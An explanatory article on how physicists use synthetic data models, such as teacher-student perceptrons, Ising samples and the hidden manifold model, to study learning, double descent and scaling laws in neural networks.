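# Statistical physics models as synthetic data for studying neural networks

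## Why physicists generate artificial data for neural networks

Statistical physics explains how matter behaves in bulk from the interactions of its many particles. Since the 1980s, physicists have applied its methods to neural networks, which also consist of many simple interacting parts. These parts are artificial neurons, arranged in layers and joined by adjustable numbers called weights, which training fits to examples. In some of this work, physicists train a network on data generated by a probabilistic recipe, called a data model, instead of on photographs or text. They then compare what the network has learned with the recipe. Some recipes come from the physics of magnets, others from the theory of grammar. The Simons Foundation supports a collaboration on the physics of learning that studies how the structure of data interacts with network architecture and the course of training.

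### Why learnable data must have structure

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Learning an arbitrary function of so many variables is infeasible because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a cube. Sampling a function only at the cube's corners takes 8 measurements in three dimensions and 2ᵈ in d dimensions, which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 50.

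If P examples fill a d-dimensional space, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d). Ten times as many examples bring neighbours ten times closer on a line, but less than 5% closer in 50 dimensions. A learner that can rely only on similar inputs having similar labels needs close neighbours, so the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with d.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 10⁷ labelled photographs. The paper puts ImageNet's effective dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe the images, at about 50, and compares the 10⁷ images with e⁵⁰, which it rounds to 10²⁰. In fact, e⁵⁰ is closer to 5 × 10²¹, and Pope and colleagues, whom the paper cites for the dimension, estimated it at between 26 and 43. But even e²⁶ is about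 2 × 10¹¹, some twenty thousand times the number of images in ImageNet. By 2021 the best networks nevertheless labelled over 88% of its test images correctly, so the rule that connects photographs to labels must be far from arbitrary.

Identifying the structure is harder. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reviews the classical candidates. Smoothness helps only if the function's number of derivatives grows in proportion to the input dimension, which is implausible. Images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the pixel count, but that dimension is still in the tens or more. Older methods that compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity can also exploit both properties, yet they often do much worse than deep networks. A third candidate is that the label depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer can already discover those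 combinations, so this idea does not explain the benefit of depth.

Researchers can inspect every training image, but data distributions "have defied simple characterization", as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) put it in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers also cannot vary the structure of natural data at will. Pope and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether effective dimension affects the number of examples a network needs. They could only estimate the dimension of real datasets, so they also used an image generator, a network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture. By setting all but a chosen number of these inputs to zero, they made pictures of two dog breeds with a dimension of at most 16, 32, 64 or 128. The classifier needed more examples to reach the same error when the dimension was higher, but enlarging the pictures made almost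 no difference. The trend on real datasets was similar but less clean.

That experiment is a partial step toward a data model. It has one adjustable parameter, but the generator was trained on ImageNet, and the images' other properties remained as poorly understood as before.

### A data model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and two visible bits each copy it independently with 90% accuracy. The network is trained only on the visible bits. The hidden bit is a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the data without appearing in them, much as the intention to write about dogs shapes a paragraph. Researchers have to guess at such variables in natural data, but in this artificial data they can look up the hidden bit for every example and check whether anything inside the trained network corresponds to it.

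They can also compute the best possible performance. The hidden bit can be treated as the root of a small tree, with the two visible bits as its leaves. If the first leaf shows 1, the message passed up to the root is 0.9 for a hidden 1 and 0.1 for a hidden 0. Because the coin was fair, these are also the probabilities of the two hidden values. Passing them down the other branch gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 that the second leaf is 1. If both leaves show 1, multiplying the two upward messages at the root gives 0.81 for a hidden 1 and 0.01 for a hidden 0, so the hidden bit is 1 with probability of about 0.99.

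This procedure is called belief propagation. It gives exact probabilities even on a tree with thousands of nodes, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, whereas trying every combination of hidden values would take exponentially long. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues use belief propagation in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) to compute the best possible denoising of tree-structured data.

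A learner is Bayes-optimal if it knows the recipe but not the hidden values and makes the best use of what it sees. In the example, it guesses the second bit from the first correctly 82% of the time. No network of any size can beat that, so one that scores 80% has almost nothing left to learn. For photographs, there is no comparable ceiling to measure against. Researchers can also vary the reliability of copying while keeping everything else the same. As they lower it from 0.9 towards 0.5, where the visible bits become independent, they can measure how the number of examples needed for a stated accuracy (the sample complexity) changes.

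Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, a finer measure than the share of correct guesses. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows. In the two-bit example, with logarithms to base 2, a network that always answers fifty-fifty scores 1 bit. An overconfident network that gives probability 0.9 to a repeat of the first bit scores 0.72, and one that gives the correct probability, 0.82, scores 0.68. This is the lowest possible score, and it equals the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol when the earlier ones are known. Nobody knows the conditional entropy of natural text, so *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós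 and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from above using the losses of trained models.

A context-free grammar extends trees of this kind to data closer to language. It is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb", another might replace "noun phrase" with either "the dog" or "a child", and a third might replace "verb" with "sleeps" or "sings". These rules produce four sentences. Assigning a probability to each choice turns the grammar into a data model, whose latent variables are the symbols that don't appear in the final sentence, such as "noun phrase" and "verb".

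### What physics contributes

The Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet in statistical physics, is a lattice of variables called spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbouring pairs have lower energy when they agree. At temperature T, a configuration with energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), which is called the Boltzmann distribution. If two spins have energy −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ, they agree about 88% of the time at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10. Physicists can generate data by sampling configurations from this distribution, since each one can serve as a small black-and-white image.

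Physicists summarise the state of many spins with a number called an order parameter. One example is the magnetisation, or average spin, which is enough to distinguish a magnet from a non-magnet. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) describes the simplest case, where every spin interacts equally with every other. In suitable units, the magnetisation M satisfies M = tanh(M/T). Above T = 1, the only solution is zero. Below T = 1, there are two more solutions, one positive and one negative, which reach about ±0.86 at T = 2/3. This sudden change in behaviour at a threshold is called a phase transition.

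The transition is sharp only for infinitely many spins; in a finite system the change is steep but smooth. Physicists take the infinite limit because it makes the mathematics tractable and the results are usually accurate for large finite systems. Simon and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which follows from a limit of infinitely many particles and accurately describes finite amounts of real gas. Theorists of learning take the number of weights, inputs or examples to infinity, often letting several grow together at a fixed ratio. A common order parameter is the overlap between the weights of a fixed network that labels the inputs (the teacher) and those of a network that trains to reproduce the labels (the student). When the overlap jumps at some number of examples, learning has a phase transition.

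In a spin glass, some pairs of spins favour agreement and others favour opposition, at random. With three spins, if two pairs favour agreement and the third favours opposition, no arrangement can satisfy all three pairs. In a large system, such conflicts produce a great many competing low-energy states. A piece of spin glass has far too many couplings to write down, so physicists draw them from a probability distribution and look for properties that are the same in almost every draw.

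Mézard applies this step to machine learning. The weights correspond to the spins, the training error to the energy, and the dataset to the random couplings. A theorist then needs a probability distribution over datasets. A single collection of cat and dog photographs does not provide one, and a theory based on it may explain only that collection. This is a reason to use artificial data apart from the wish for control. It is also a demanding one, because the distribution has to keep some essential features of real data and still be simple enough to analyse.

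When physicists use a spin glass as a data model, its spins are the network's inputs. This is easy to confuse with a better-known use of spin glasses in deep learning theory, where the glass describes the network's weights. In early work of that kind, researchers compared the training error, as a function of all the weights, to the energy of a spin glass and concluded that bad local minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the assumptions behind the comparison remain unverified for practical networks. Mézard adds that simple training methods find good weights far more easily than a spin glass's rough energy landscape would suggest.

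### Two facts about training

A scaling law is a power-law relation between a network's error and its resources, such as the number of training examples P. The power is called the scaling exponent. If the error falls as P^(−0.5), halving it takes four times the data. If it falls as P^(−0.1), halving it takes about a thousand times the data. The curse of dimensionality is that the guaranteed exponent shrinks as the input dimension d grows. For a function known only to have a bounded slope, it is about 1/d, so at d = 50 halving the error takes some 10¹⁵ times the data. Measured exponents are much larger than that. For text, cross-entropy falls towards the conditional entropy rather than zero, so the power law describes the excess over the conditional entropy. Simon and colleagues judge that, despite recent progress, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

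Networks can also learn in two quite different ways. In a reproduction of a 2019 experiment, a student network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a teacher network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. Only a multiplier on the student's output changed between runs. With the multiplier at 0.1, the student's weights grew and lined up with the teacher's directions, which is called feature learning. With it at 30, the weights hardly moved, but the error still fell because many tiny changes added up. This is called lazy training. A lazy network recombines the features its random starting weights provide. It is much easier to analyse, but it cannot adapt its internal representation to hidden structure in the data, so a theory of lazy networks may explain little about the networks people use.

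### The data models, and how far their results carry

The oldest data models have structure only in the labels ("Teacher and student networks with random inputs"). Later models place the inputs on a low-dimensional surface ("Inputs that lie on a hidden low-dimensional surface") or use configurations of magnets as data ("Samples from Ising models and spin glasses"). A layered grammar with random rules serves first as a labelling task ("Classification with the Random Hierarchy Model"), then as a source of text ("Next-token prediction on hierarchical data") and of training data for image-style generators ("Diffusion models trained on hierarchical data"). Other models make some rules far more likely than others ("Random grammars with unequal rule weights") or build data from randomly connected clusters ("Percolation clusters as a model of data").

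The most modest success with such a model is an exact result about the model itself, like the 82% ceiling above. That result is certain, but it may depend on a feature that natural data lack.

A qualitative match, in which an effect derived in the data model also appears in networks trained on real data, is stronger evidence. In Favero's thesis, for example, a theory based on artificial grammars predicts a phase transition in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and experiments with images and with text confirmed it. Such agreement supports the theory's description of the data, though a different mechanism could produce a similar effect.

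The hardest test is to predict a number for natural data without fitting it to the network's results. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues come closest in "Predicting the scaling exponents of language models". From two measured statistics of text, they predicted scaling exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The results from the networks they trained agreed with these predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range tested. The test covered dependencies across a few tens of tokens, far fewer than large language models handle. The derivation uses no synthetic data model, but earlier work on artificial grammars suggested its central idea, that more data lets a network use longer stretches of context. Data models therefore contributed only indirectly to the two predictions.

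## Teacher and student networks with random inputs

In the oldest data model for neural networks, each input is a list of N independent random numbers, so the inputs have no pattern. A fixed teacher network labels each input, and a student network trains on P labelled examples. The student has only the teacher's weights to learn, which the theorist has drawn at random.

In the simplest version, both networks are perceptrons, the single-neuron classifiers that Frank Rosenblatt introduced around 1960. A perceptron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. Its N weights form an arrow in N-dimensional space, and the perceptron outputs +1 for inputs on the arrow's side of the perpendicular plane.

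Physicists came to the teacher-student model by studying memory. In the 1980s Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many inputs with coin-flip labels a perceptron can store. For a perceptron with N weights, the limit is 2N if the weights are continuous, and others found a limit of about 0.83N if they are +1 or −1, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recount in their review *Neural networks*. Coin-flip labels can only be memorised, but Gardner and Bernard Derrida then used a second perceptron, the teacher, to supply the labels, which made it possible to study how well the student does on inputs it has never seen.

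### From an angle to an error rate

The overlap R is the cosine of the angle between the student's arrow and the teacher's. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the student's error on new inputs as arccos(R)/π.

The formula follows from the geometry of the two arrows, which span a plane. Only an input's projection onto that plane affects either output, and because the inputs are random, the projection is equally likely to point in any direction. In the plane, the lines perpendicular to the two arrows cross at the same angle θ as the arrows. The networks disagree exactly when the projection falls in one of the two wedges between these lines. The wedges cover 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the probability of disagreement is θ/π.

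At R = 0, the error is 50%, the same as random guessing. At R = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the error is about 14%. At R = 0.99, the error is still 4.5%.

### What the replica method delivers

The remaining step is to find R for a given number of examples. Physicists let N and P grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N and count the students that label all P examples correctly. Z denotes this count, or the corresponding volume if the weights are continuous.

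Averaging Z over all possible datasets is misleading, because for a few unusual datasets enormous numbers of wrong students fit every example, and these datasets dominate the average. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, so that there are 2ᴺ possible students. A student with error ε matches the teacher on all P random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ. Multiplying this by the number of students at each overlap gives the average number of wrong students that fit every example, which drops below one at about P = 1.45N. The correct threshold is about 1.25N. The logarithm of Z, divided by N, avoids this problem because in a large system it is nearly the same for every dataset.

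The average of ln Z is hard to compute directly, so the replica method obtains it as the slope of the average of Zⁿ at n = 0. For whole numbers n, Zⁿ counts groups of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same dataset. Averaging over datasets removes the individual examples and leaves an expression that depends only on the replicas' overlaps with the teacher and with one another. Assuming that all replicas are interchangeable reduces these overlaps to two numbers, which are equal for a Bayes-optimal learner. The theorist then extends the expression from whole numbers to n = 0 and finds the overlap that dominates as N grows. This gives R as a function of α, which determines the whole learning curve.

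A formula derived for whole numbers is not guaranteed to hold near zero, so the method's results remained conjectures for decades. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the formula for perceptrons and a broad class of other single-layer teachers. It has one term for the learner's prior knowledge of the weights, another, multiplied by α, for the information from an example, and a third that couples the two. Changing the kind of weights therefore changes only the first term, but it can affect learning drastically.

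### Smooth and sudden learning

With continuous weights, the error falls smoothly, eventually in proportion to 1/α. With weights of +1 or −1, it falls smoothly at first and then drops to zero at α ≈ 1.249. Gardner and Derrida, Géza Györgyi, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby worked out this transition around 1990. Above this threshold, the teacher's weights are the only ones that fit the training set, as *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* explains. The threshold is not far above the minimum of N examples that any learner needs, since the teacher has N unknown bits and each label reveals at most one.

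Kinzel explains the jump using a version that needs no replicas. Training is very noisy, so the student often keeps weights that get examples wrong. Its overlap R with the teacher then minimises a·arccos(R)/π − S(R), where a is α divided by the temperature, and S(R) is the logarithm of the number of binary students at overlap R, divided by N. The first term favours students close to the teacher, while the second favours overlaps that many students share. Both terms are zero at R = 1, the second because only one student is identical to the teacher. Below a = 1.69, there is a lower minimum at a smaller R. At a = 1.69 that minimum is at R ≈ 0.58, so in equilibrium the error falls from about 30% to zero in one step. The poorer solution remains as a metastable state up to a = 2.08, just as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

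Metastable states matter for practical algorithms. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues compared the lowest possible error with that of an efficient message-passing algorithm, a relative of belief propagation. For continuous weights, some of them zero, the algorithm achieved the lowest possible error at every α, and ordinary logistic regression came very close. For binary weights, the algorithm finds the teacher only above α ≈ 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the teacher's weights, but Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that finds them and suspected that none exists.

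Another teacher outputs +1 when the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 when it is close to zero. With binary weights and a suitable cutoff, N examples are enough in principle, which is the minimum set by a counting argument. The message-passing algorithm needs about 1.57N. A standard network with two hidden layers learned only an approximation of the rule, and it needed far more data and many more training steps.

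Fitting the training data does not guarantee better predictions on new inputs. In a parity machine, several perceptrons each receive a separate part of the input, and the machine's output is the product of their outputs. Kinzel describes students that reproduce every training label but do no better than chance on new inputs until the number of training examples passes a threshold.

### Hidden units, the plateau and specialisation

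Physicists use the committee machine to study how the parts of a network come to divide up a task, which a single perceptron can't show. In a committee machine, a few hidden units each receive the whole input, and the network combines their outputs by majority vote or by a sum. In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla, and independently Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze, analysed how a student network of this kind learns online, with each example used for one training step and then discarded.

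Let xᵢ be the weighted sum that enters the student's hidden unit i, and yₖ the one that enters the teacher's unit k. A training step with learning rate η adds (η/N)·δᵢ times the input to the weights of unit i, where δᵢ is the error of the output multiplied by the slope of the unit's response. Two sets of overlaps describe the student: Rᵢₖ between its unit i and the teacher's unit k, and Qᵢⱼ between its own units i and j. Each step changes them by an amount of order 1/N. Over many steps the randomness averages out, and α, the number of examples seen divided by N, acts as time:

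dRᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₖ⟩

dQᵢⱼ/dα = η⟨δᵢxⱼ + δⱼxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδⱼ⟩

The angle brackets denote averages over random inputs. With many independent inputs, the sums x and y follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose variances and correlations are the overlaps. The equations therefore depend only on R, Q and the fixed teacher. With three hidden units in each network, 15 numbers replace the student's 3N weights.

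Solving the equations gives a learning curve in three stages. The error first falls quickly, as every student unit moves towards the average of the teacher's units. Then it hardly changes for a long time. Identical units receive identical updates, so a perfectly symmetric student would stay symmetric. Kinzel describes the symmetric state as a fixed point that attracts the network from almost every direction and repels it weakly along one or a few. Tiny differences from the random starting weights grow along those directions until each student unit lines up with a different teacher unit, which physicists call specialisation, and the error falls to zero.

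Specialisation also occurs when the student learns from a fixed dataset. According to Gabrié and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal student specialises only above a critical α, and below it a committee machine does no better than a linear model. They also report that if the student has more hidden units than the teacher and the weights from the hidden units to the output are fixed, the extra units add only noise and the error rises. If those weights are trained, several student units copy the same teacher unit, and averaging their errors in the output lowers the overall error.

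Kinzel notes that plateaus also appear when people train networks on practical tasks. This qualitative similarity makes the symmetry explanation plausible there too, but natural data have no teacher network whose units could be compared with the student's to confirm it.

### The error peak that came before double descent

A student with a linear output can fit the ±1 labels by least squares, using the smallest weights when several solutions fit equally well. For a perceptron teacher and large N, the overlap is √(2α(1−α)/(π−2α)) below α = 1 and √(2(α−1)/(2α+π−4)) above it. The error falls from 50% to about 33% at α = 0.62, then rises back to 50% at α = 1, where the student has learned nothing useful from N examples. It falls to 21% at α = 2.

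This happens because at P = N there are as many labels to fit as weights, so in general exactly one solution fits them all. A linear student can't reproduce a teacher that outputs only +1 and −1. The mismatch acts like noise, and fitting it exactly requires very large weights. With fewer examples, many solutions fit exactly, including some with small weights. With more examples, the student can no longer fit every label exactly, and the noise averages out.

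Researchers now call this shape double descent, a name that *Jitter* (2021) traces to work by Mikhail Belkin in 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues found the peak with artificial data, and attributes an early theoretical result to Manfred Opper and colleagues, who published it in 1990. *Jitter* therefore dates the discovery too late when it credits Krogh and Hertz in 1992. The early curves show error against the number of examples, while much of the later discussion concerns error against model size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of curve but notes that the same instability can cause both.

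The double descent peak is the data model's best prediction about deep networks, and it depends little on the details of the data. It comes from a balance between constraints and adjustable weights, which exists for photographs as much as for random numbers. The peak is also easy to avoid. Gabrié and colleagues show that it disappears when training penalises large weights enough. In the experiments in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023), models near the threshold fitted their training data after 50 passes, but the peak did not appear with fewer than 200 passes.

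### Wide and deep teachers

The committee machines of the 1990s had only a few hidden units, however large the input. Making the networks wide and deep does not make them interesting unless there is also enough data. Cui (2024), in *Topics in statistical physics of high-dimensional machine learning*, studied students that learn from random networks with many layers. If P grows only in proportion to N, such a teacher is effectively a linear model with noise. A deep student then has no advantage over a well-tuned linear regression, which already matches the Bayes-optimal error.

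Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, studied the harder case in which the width of each layer grows in proportion to N and the number of examples P in proportion to N², so there are about as many examples as weights. With one hidden layer and relatively little data, the best student learns only a quadratic approximation to the teacher, without identifying any of the teacher's hidden units. Past a threshold amount of data, the student's units begin to align with the teacher's, starting with those that most strongly influence the output. If the teacher's response function has no quadratic part, the error stays flat up to the threshold and then drops suddenly. With two hidden layers, the layer nearest the input needs less data to align with the teacher's than the layer above it does, and deeper teachers are harder to learn.

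The predictions closely matched results for students of about 75 to 100 hidden units on 150 to 200 inputs, as long as the student started near the teacher's weights. From a random start, training stalled at the error the theory predicts for a student that has not specialised. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the time to escape this plateau grew exponentially with N, both for a sampling method and for Adam, a standard training algorithm. For output weights drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive. A student with 500 hidden units, five times as many as its teacher, reached a lower plateau but did not get past it.

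The calculation extends the replica method. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues believe it is exact when the response function has no quadratic part. For other response functions, including the widely used ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, they can neither confirm nor rule out that it is exact, although it agrees well with the simulations.

### Teachers with attention

Attention layers are the main component of transformers, the networks behind current language models. An attention layer scores every pair of tokens in a sequence, and these scores set how much each token's output depends on the other tokens. Cui analysed a small attention layer and found a phase transition in which the layer switches from relying on the tokens' positions to relying on their content as the number of training examples grows.

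*Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack of attention layers as the teacher. Each token is a list of N random numbers. The teacher combines every pair of tokens through hidden N-by-N matrices, and the label is the resulting table of attention weights. Earlier solvable models needed matrices of very low rank, but here the rank can grow in proportion to N, as it does in practical transformers. The number of examples needed again grows as N², and the optimal error changes sharply at certain thresholds. Averaging the results of several gradient-descent runs came close to the optimal error.

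Transformers usually run several attention mechanisms, or heads, in parallel. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, treat the heads as members of a committee that must detect a signal added to one token in a sequence of pure noise. The signal has a constant part and a part whose sign changes at random between sequences. In a simulation with two heads, ten tokens and N = 10,000, both heads learned the constant part almost immediately. The error then stayed on a plateau for about ten times as long before the heads separated along the direction of the sign-changing part. The theory, a small set of equations for overlaps like those of Saad and Solla, closely matches the simulation. Learning the constant part takes a number of examples proportional to N, and specialisation takes N log N.

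Attention heads in real transformers also emerge in stages, often with sudden changes in the loss, and many are redundant. Sagitova and colleagues reproduce both features in a model where redundant heads add noise that the standard softmax formula for attention weights can't suppress. With a modified formula that lets heads switch off, the model reaches the optimal error.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives a sudden jump at a critical number of examples for attention heads that copy an earlier token. This number grows as L ln²L with the sequence length L. For attention without the softmax, it is larger by a factor of order √(LV), where V is the number of possible tokens.

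### What random inputs leave out

The perceptron's error falls as 1/P, so its scaling exponent is 1, more than five times the exponents measured on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Loss and error rate are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that the model lacks something important.

The teacher-student setup most obviously lacks structure in its inputs. Cui acknowledges that independent Gaussian inputs can seem too restrictive for realistic data, and shows that adding correlations brings the predicted learning curves close to those of several simple real datasets ("Inputs that lie on a hidden low-dimensional surface"). When the inputs are independent, a network can only guess a missing input number, because the others carry no information about it. Language models, by contrast, learn almost everything by predicting missing or upcoming words. Replacing the teacher with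 a Boltzmann machine, which generates correlated inputs, removes this restriction ("Samples from Ising models and spin glasses").

Independent inputs also have no neighbourhoods, and no larger parts made of smaller ones. Shuffling the N input numbers in the same way for every example leaves the learning problem unchanged, so an architecture designed to combine neighbouring pixels into edges and edges into objects has no advantage. A deep student can still outperform a shallow one if the teacher is deep, but only because the theorist built depth into the labels. Even then, extra layers in the teacher raise the number of examples needed. Explaining why depth helps with images and language requires data whose own hierarchy makes learning easier.

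## Inputs that lie on a hidden low-dimensional surface

Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. The recognisable digits lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Independent random inputs do not lie near such a surface.

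In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) tested whether this matters for training. They trained networks with one hidden layer to separate odd digits from even ones, then trained the same networks on an equal number of independent random inputs labelled by a teacher with four hidden units.

Two networks trained on MNIST from different random starting weights reached similar test errors but learned different functions. With three or more hidden units, they disagreed on test digits about as often as each was wrong. On pure noise, they disagreed more often as the networks became wider. In contrast, networks trained on random inputs recovered the weights of the teacher, the network that generated their labels, and agreed on all inputs once they had at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

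The learning curves also differed, with a long plateau before specialisation for random inputs but no visible plateau for MNIST. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues qualified this result in the version of the paper published in 2020, where they trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The larger networks first reached the error of a network with a single hidden unit, and only later improved on it. Networks trained on real images therefore also pass through an unspecialised stage, but it is hard to see in a single learning curve.

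### The hidden manifold model

The hidden manifold model is a data model designed to reproduce both effects. It generates an example with N inputs in four steps:

1. Draw D independent Gaussian numbers c₁, …, c_D. These are the latent coordinates.
2. Mix them with a table F of D × N numbers, which stays fixed for the whole dataset: uᵢ = (c₁F₁ᵢ + … + c_D F_Dᵢ)/√D.
3. Apply a nonlinear function f to each result. The numbers xᵢ = f(uᵢ) are the input.
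4. Feed the latent coordinates, not the input, to a random two-layer teacher. Its output is the label.

If f is the sign function, each pixel is +1 on one side of a plane through the latent space and −1 on the other. ReLU gave qualitatively the same results. Some nonlinearity is necessary, because without it the inputs lie in a flat D-dimensional subspace. Training then never changes the weight components perpendicular to that subspace, so two networks disagree on noise simply because those components started out different.

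Goldt, Mézard and colleagues compared this model, with D = 10, to models that have either inputs on a low-dimensional surface or labels that depend on latent coordinates, but not both. Random inputs have no latent coordinates, so their labels cannot strictly depend on any. As an approximation, the researchers trained a network on MNIST to an error of about 5% and used it to label random inputs.

| Inputs | Source of the labels | Wide networks agree on noise | Visible plateau |
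|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | odd or even | no | no |
| Independent random | random teacher acting on the inputs | yes | yes |
| Independent random | network trained on MNIST | yes | yes |
| On a hidden surface | random teacher acting on the inputs | yes | yes |
| On a hidden surface | random teacher acting on the latent coordinates | no | no |

Only the full model, with both hidden-surface inputs and latent labels, behaves like MNIST. Another effect requires hidden-surface inputs but not latent labels. After a single pass through CIFAR10, nearly every network classifies some images correctly, and almost none classifies others correctly. Hidden-surface inputs also produced these easy and hard examples, whichever teacher labelled them, but independent inputs did not. Shuffling the labels removed the effect in every dataset, so structured inputs alone do not produce it.

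MNIST images have an estimated dimension D of about 14, out of N = 784 input dimensions, and CIFAR10 images have about 35, out of 3,072. The small ratio of D to N matters because wider networks can overfit when the ratio is larger. When Goldt, Mézard and colleagues set D to 250 and N to 500, adding hidden units led to overfitting and increased the test error on the latent task.

If F is random, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, has no advantage on this data, just as with independent inputs. The model also lacks a hierarchy of parts, because it generates the pixels from the latent coordinates in a single step.

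### Why a Gaussian description works

The pixels in this model are not Gaussian. With the sign function, each takes only two values. But the student's output depends on them only through the weighted sums that enter its hidden units, λₖ = (wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖ_N x_N)/√N, and the label depends only on the teacher's weighted sums of latent coordinates, νₘ. By the Gaussian equivalence property, all these sums are jointly Gaussian when N and D grow at a fixed ratio and the number of hidden units stays fixed.

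The reason is a version of the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent terms approaches a bell curve if no term dominates. Pixels are not independent, since they share the same latent coordinates, but for random F the correlation between uᵢ and uⱼ is only about 1/√D, or 0.04 at D = 500. Together, these weak correlations affect the variances and covariances of the sums, but their effect on more complicated statistics vanishes as N grows.

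Let b be the average of u·f(u) for a standard Gaussian variable u. If f averages to zero, the covariance between pixels i and j is b² times the correlation between uᵢ and uⱼ. For the sign function, b is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so in the sums each pixel behaves like the linear term 0.80·uᵢ plus independent noise of variance 0.36.

This makes training solvable because a Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. The averages that drive each training step therefore depend only on overlaps, as in Saad and Solla's equations for independent inputs. However, hidden-surface inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the overlaps change faster where the variance is larger. A theorist must therefore track the overlaps separately for each level of variance, so each overlap becomes a function of the variance instead of a single number.

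Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved the property for one-layer generators, under conditions on the weights. Roughly, no weight may dominate, and the student's weights must not point in certain directions along which the dependence between pixels adds up. With ReLU pixels, for example, the guarantee does not cover a hidden unit that gives all pixels the same weight. A student's weights change during training, so conditions that hold at the start may fail later.

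For deeper generators, the property is a conjecture, which Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues supported with simulations. In one simulation, a generator with about 6.3 million trained parameters turned 3,072 random numbers, the latent coordinates, into pictures resembling CIFAR10. The equations used only the generator's covariances among pixels and between pixels and latent coordinates, and they closely predicted the error of a student with two hidden units throughout a single training run. The pictures were fairly realistic, but the labels came from a random teacher acting on the latent coordinates.

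### Learning curves on real images

Real images have no known latent coordinates. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets with a teacher-student model* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for them when the student trains only its last layer. The earlier layers, which may be random or already trained, turn each image into a list of features. The paper replaces these features with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances, then calculates the student's error on those variables.

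Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Theorists can predict its error without identifying a teacher, because every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels leads to the same prediction. That prediction depends only on the covariances of the features and their correlations with the labels. Loureiro and colleagues measured both on all 70,000 images of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, then predicted the error of students trained on smaller samples.

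The predictions matched closely, including the position and height of the double descent peak. On MNIST, they worked for raw pixels, random features and a fixed transform designed for images. On Fashion-MNIST, they worked at several stages of training for the 2,352 features of a network trained to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below. By the end of training, those features varied in only 380 independent directions. If the variances of the features fall off as a power law, the same theory gives power-law learning curves ("Predicting the scaling exponents of language models").

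The theory could succeed here even if the images were far from Gaussian, because the squared error of ridge regression depends only on second-order statistics, and random matrix theory shows that these behave alike for a broad class of distributions. Agreement weakened when the sample approached the size of the full dataset, because the theory assumes a teacher that the student can eventually recover exactly. The predicted error therefore goes to zero, while the error on real images does not.

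### Where the stand-in fails

For the same Fashion-MNIST students, the prediction was clearly off when Loureiro and colleagues measured the share of wrong labels instead of the squared error. That share depends on how often the student's output falls on the wrong side of zero, which covariances alone don't determine.

Logistic regression, a standard classification method, gave a similar result. The theory predicted its learning curve on artificial pictures from a generator trained on CIFAR10, but not on the real CIFAR10 photographs. The distribution of the student's outputs on the real photographs differed from a bell curve, especially in the tails. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because a trained network had labelled the artificial pictures, while the photographs kept their original labels.

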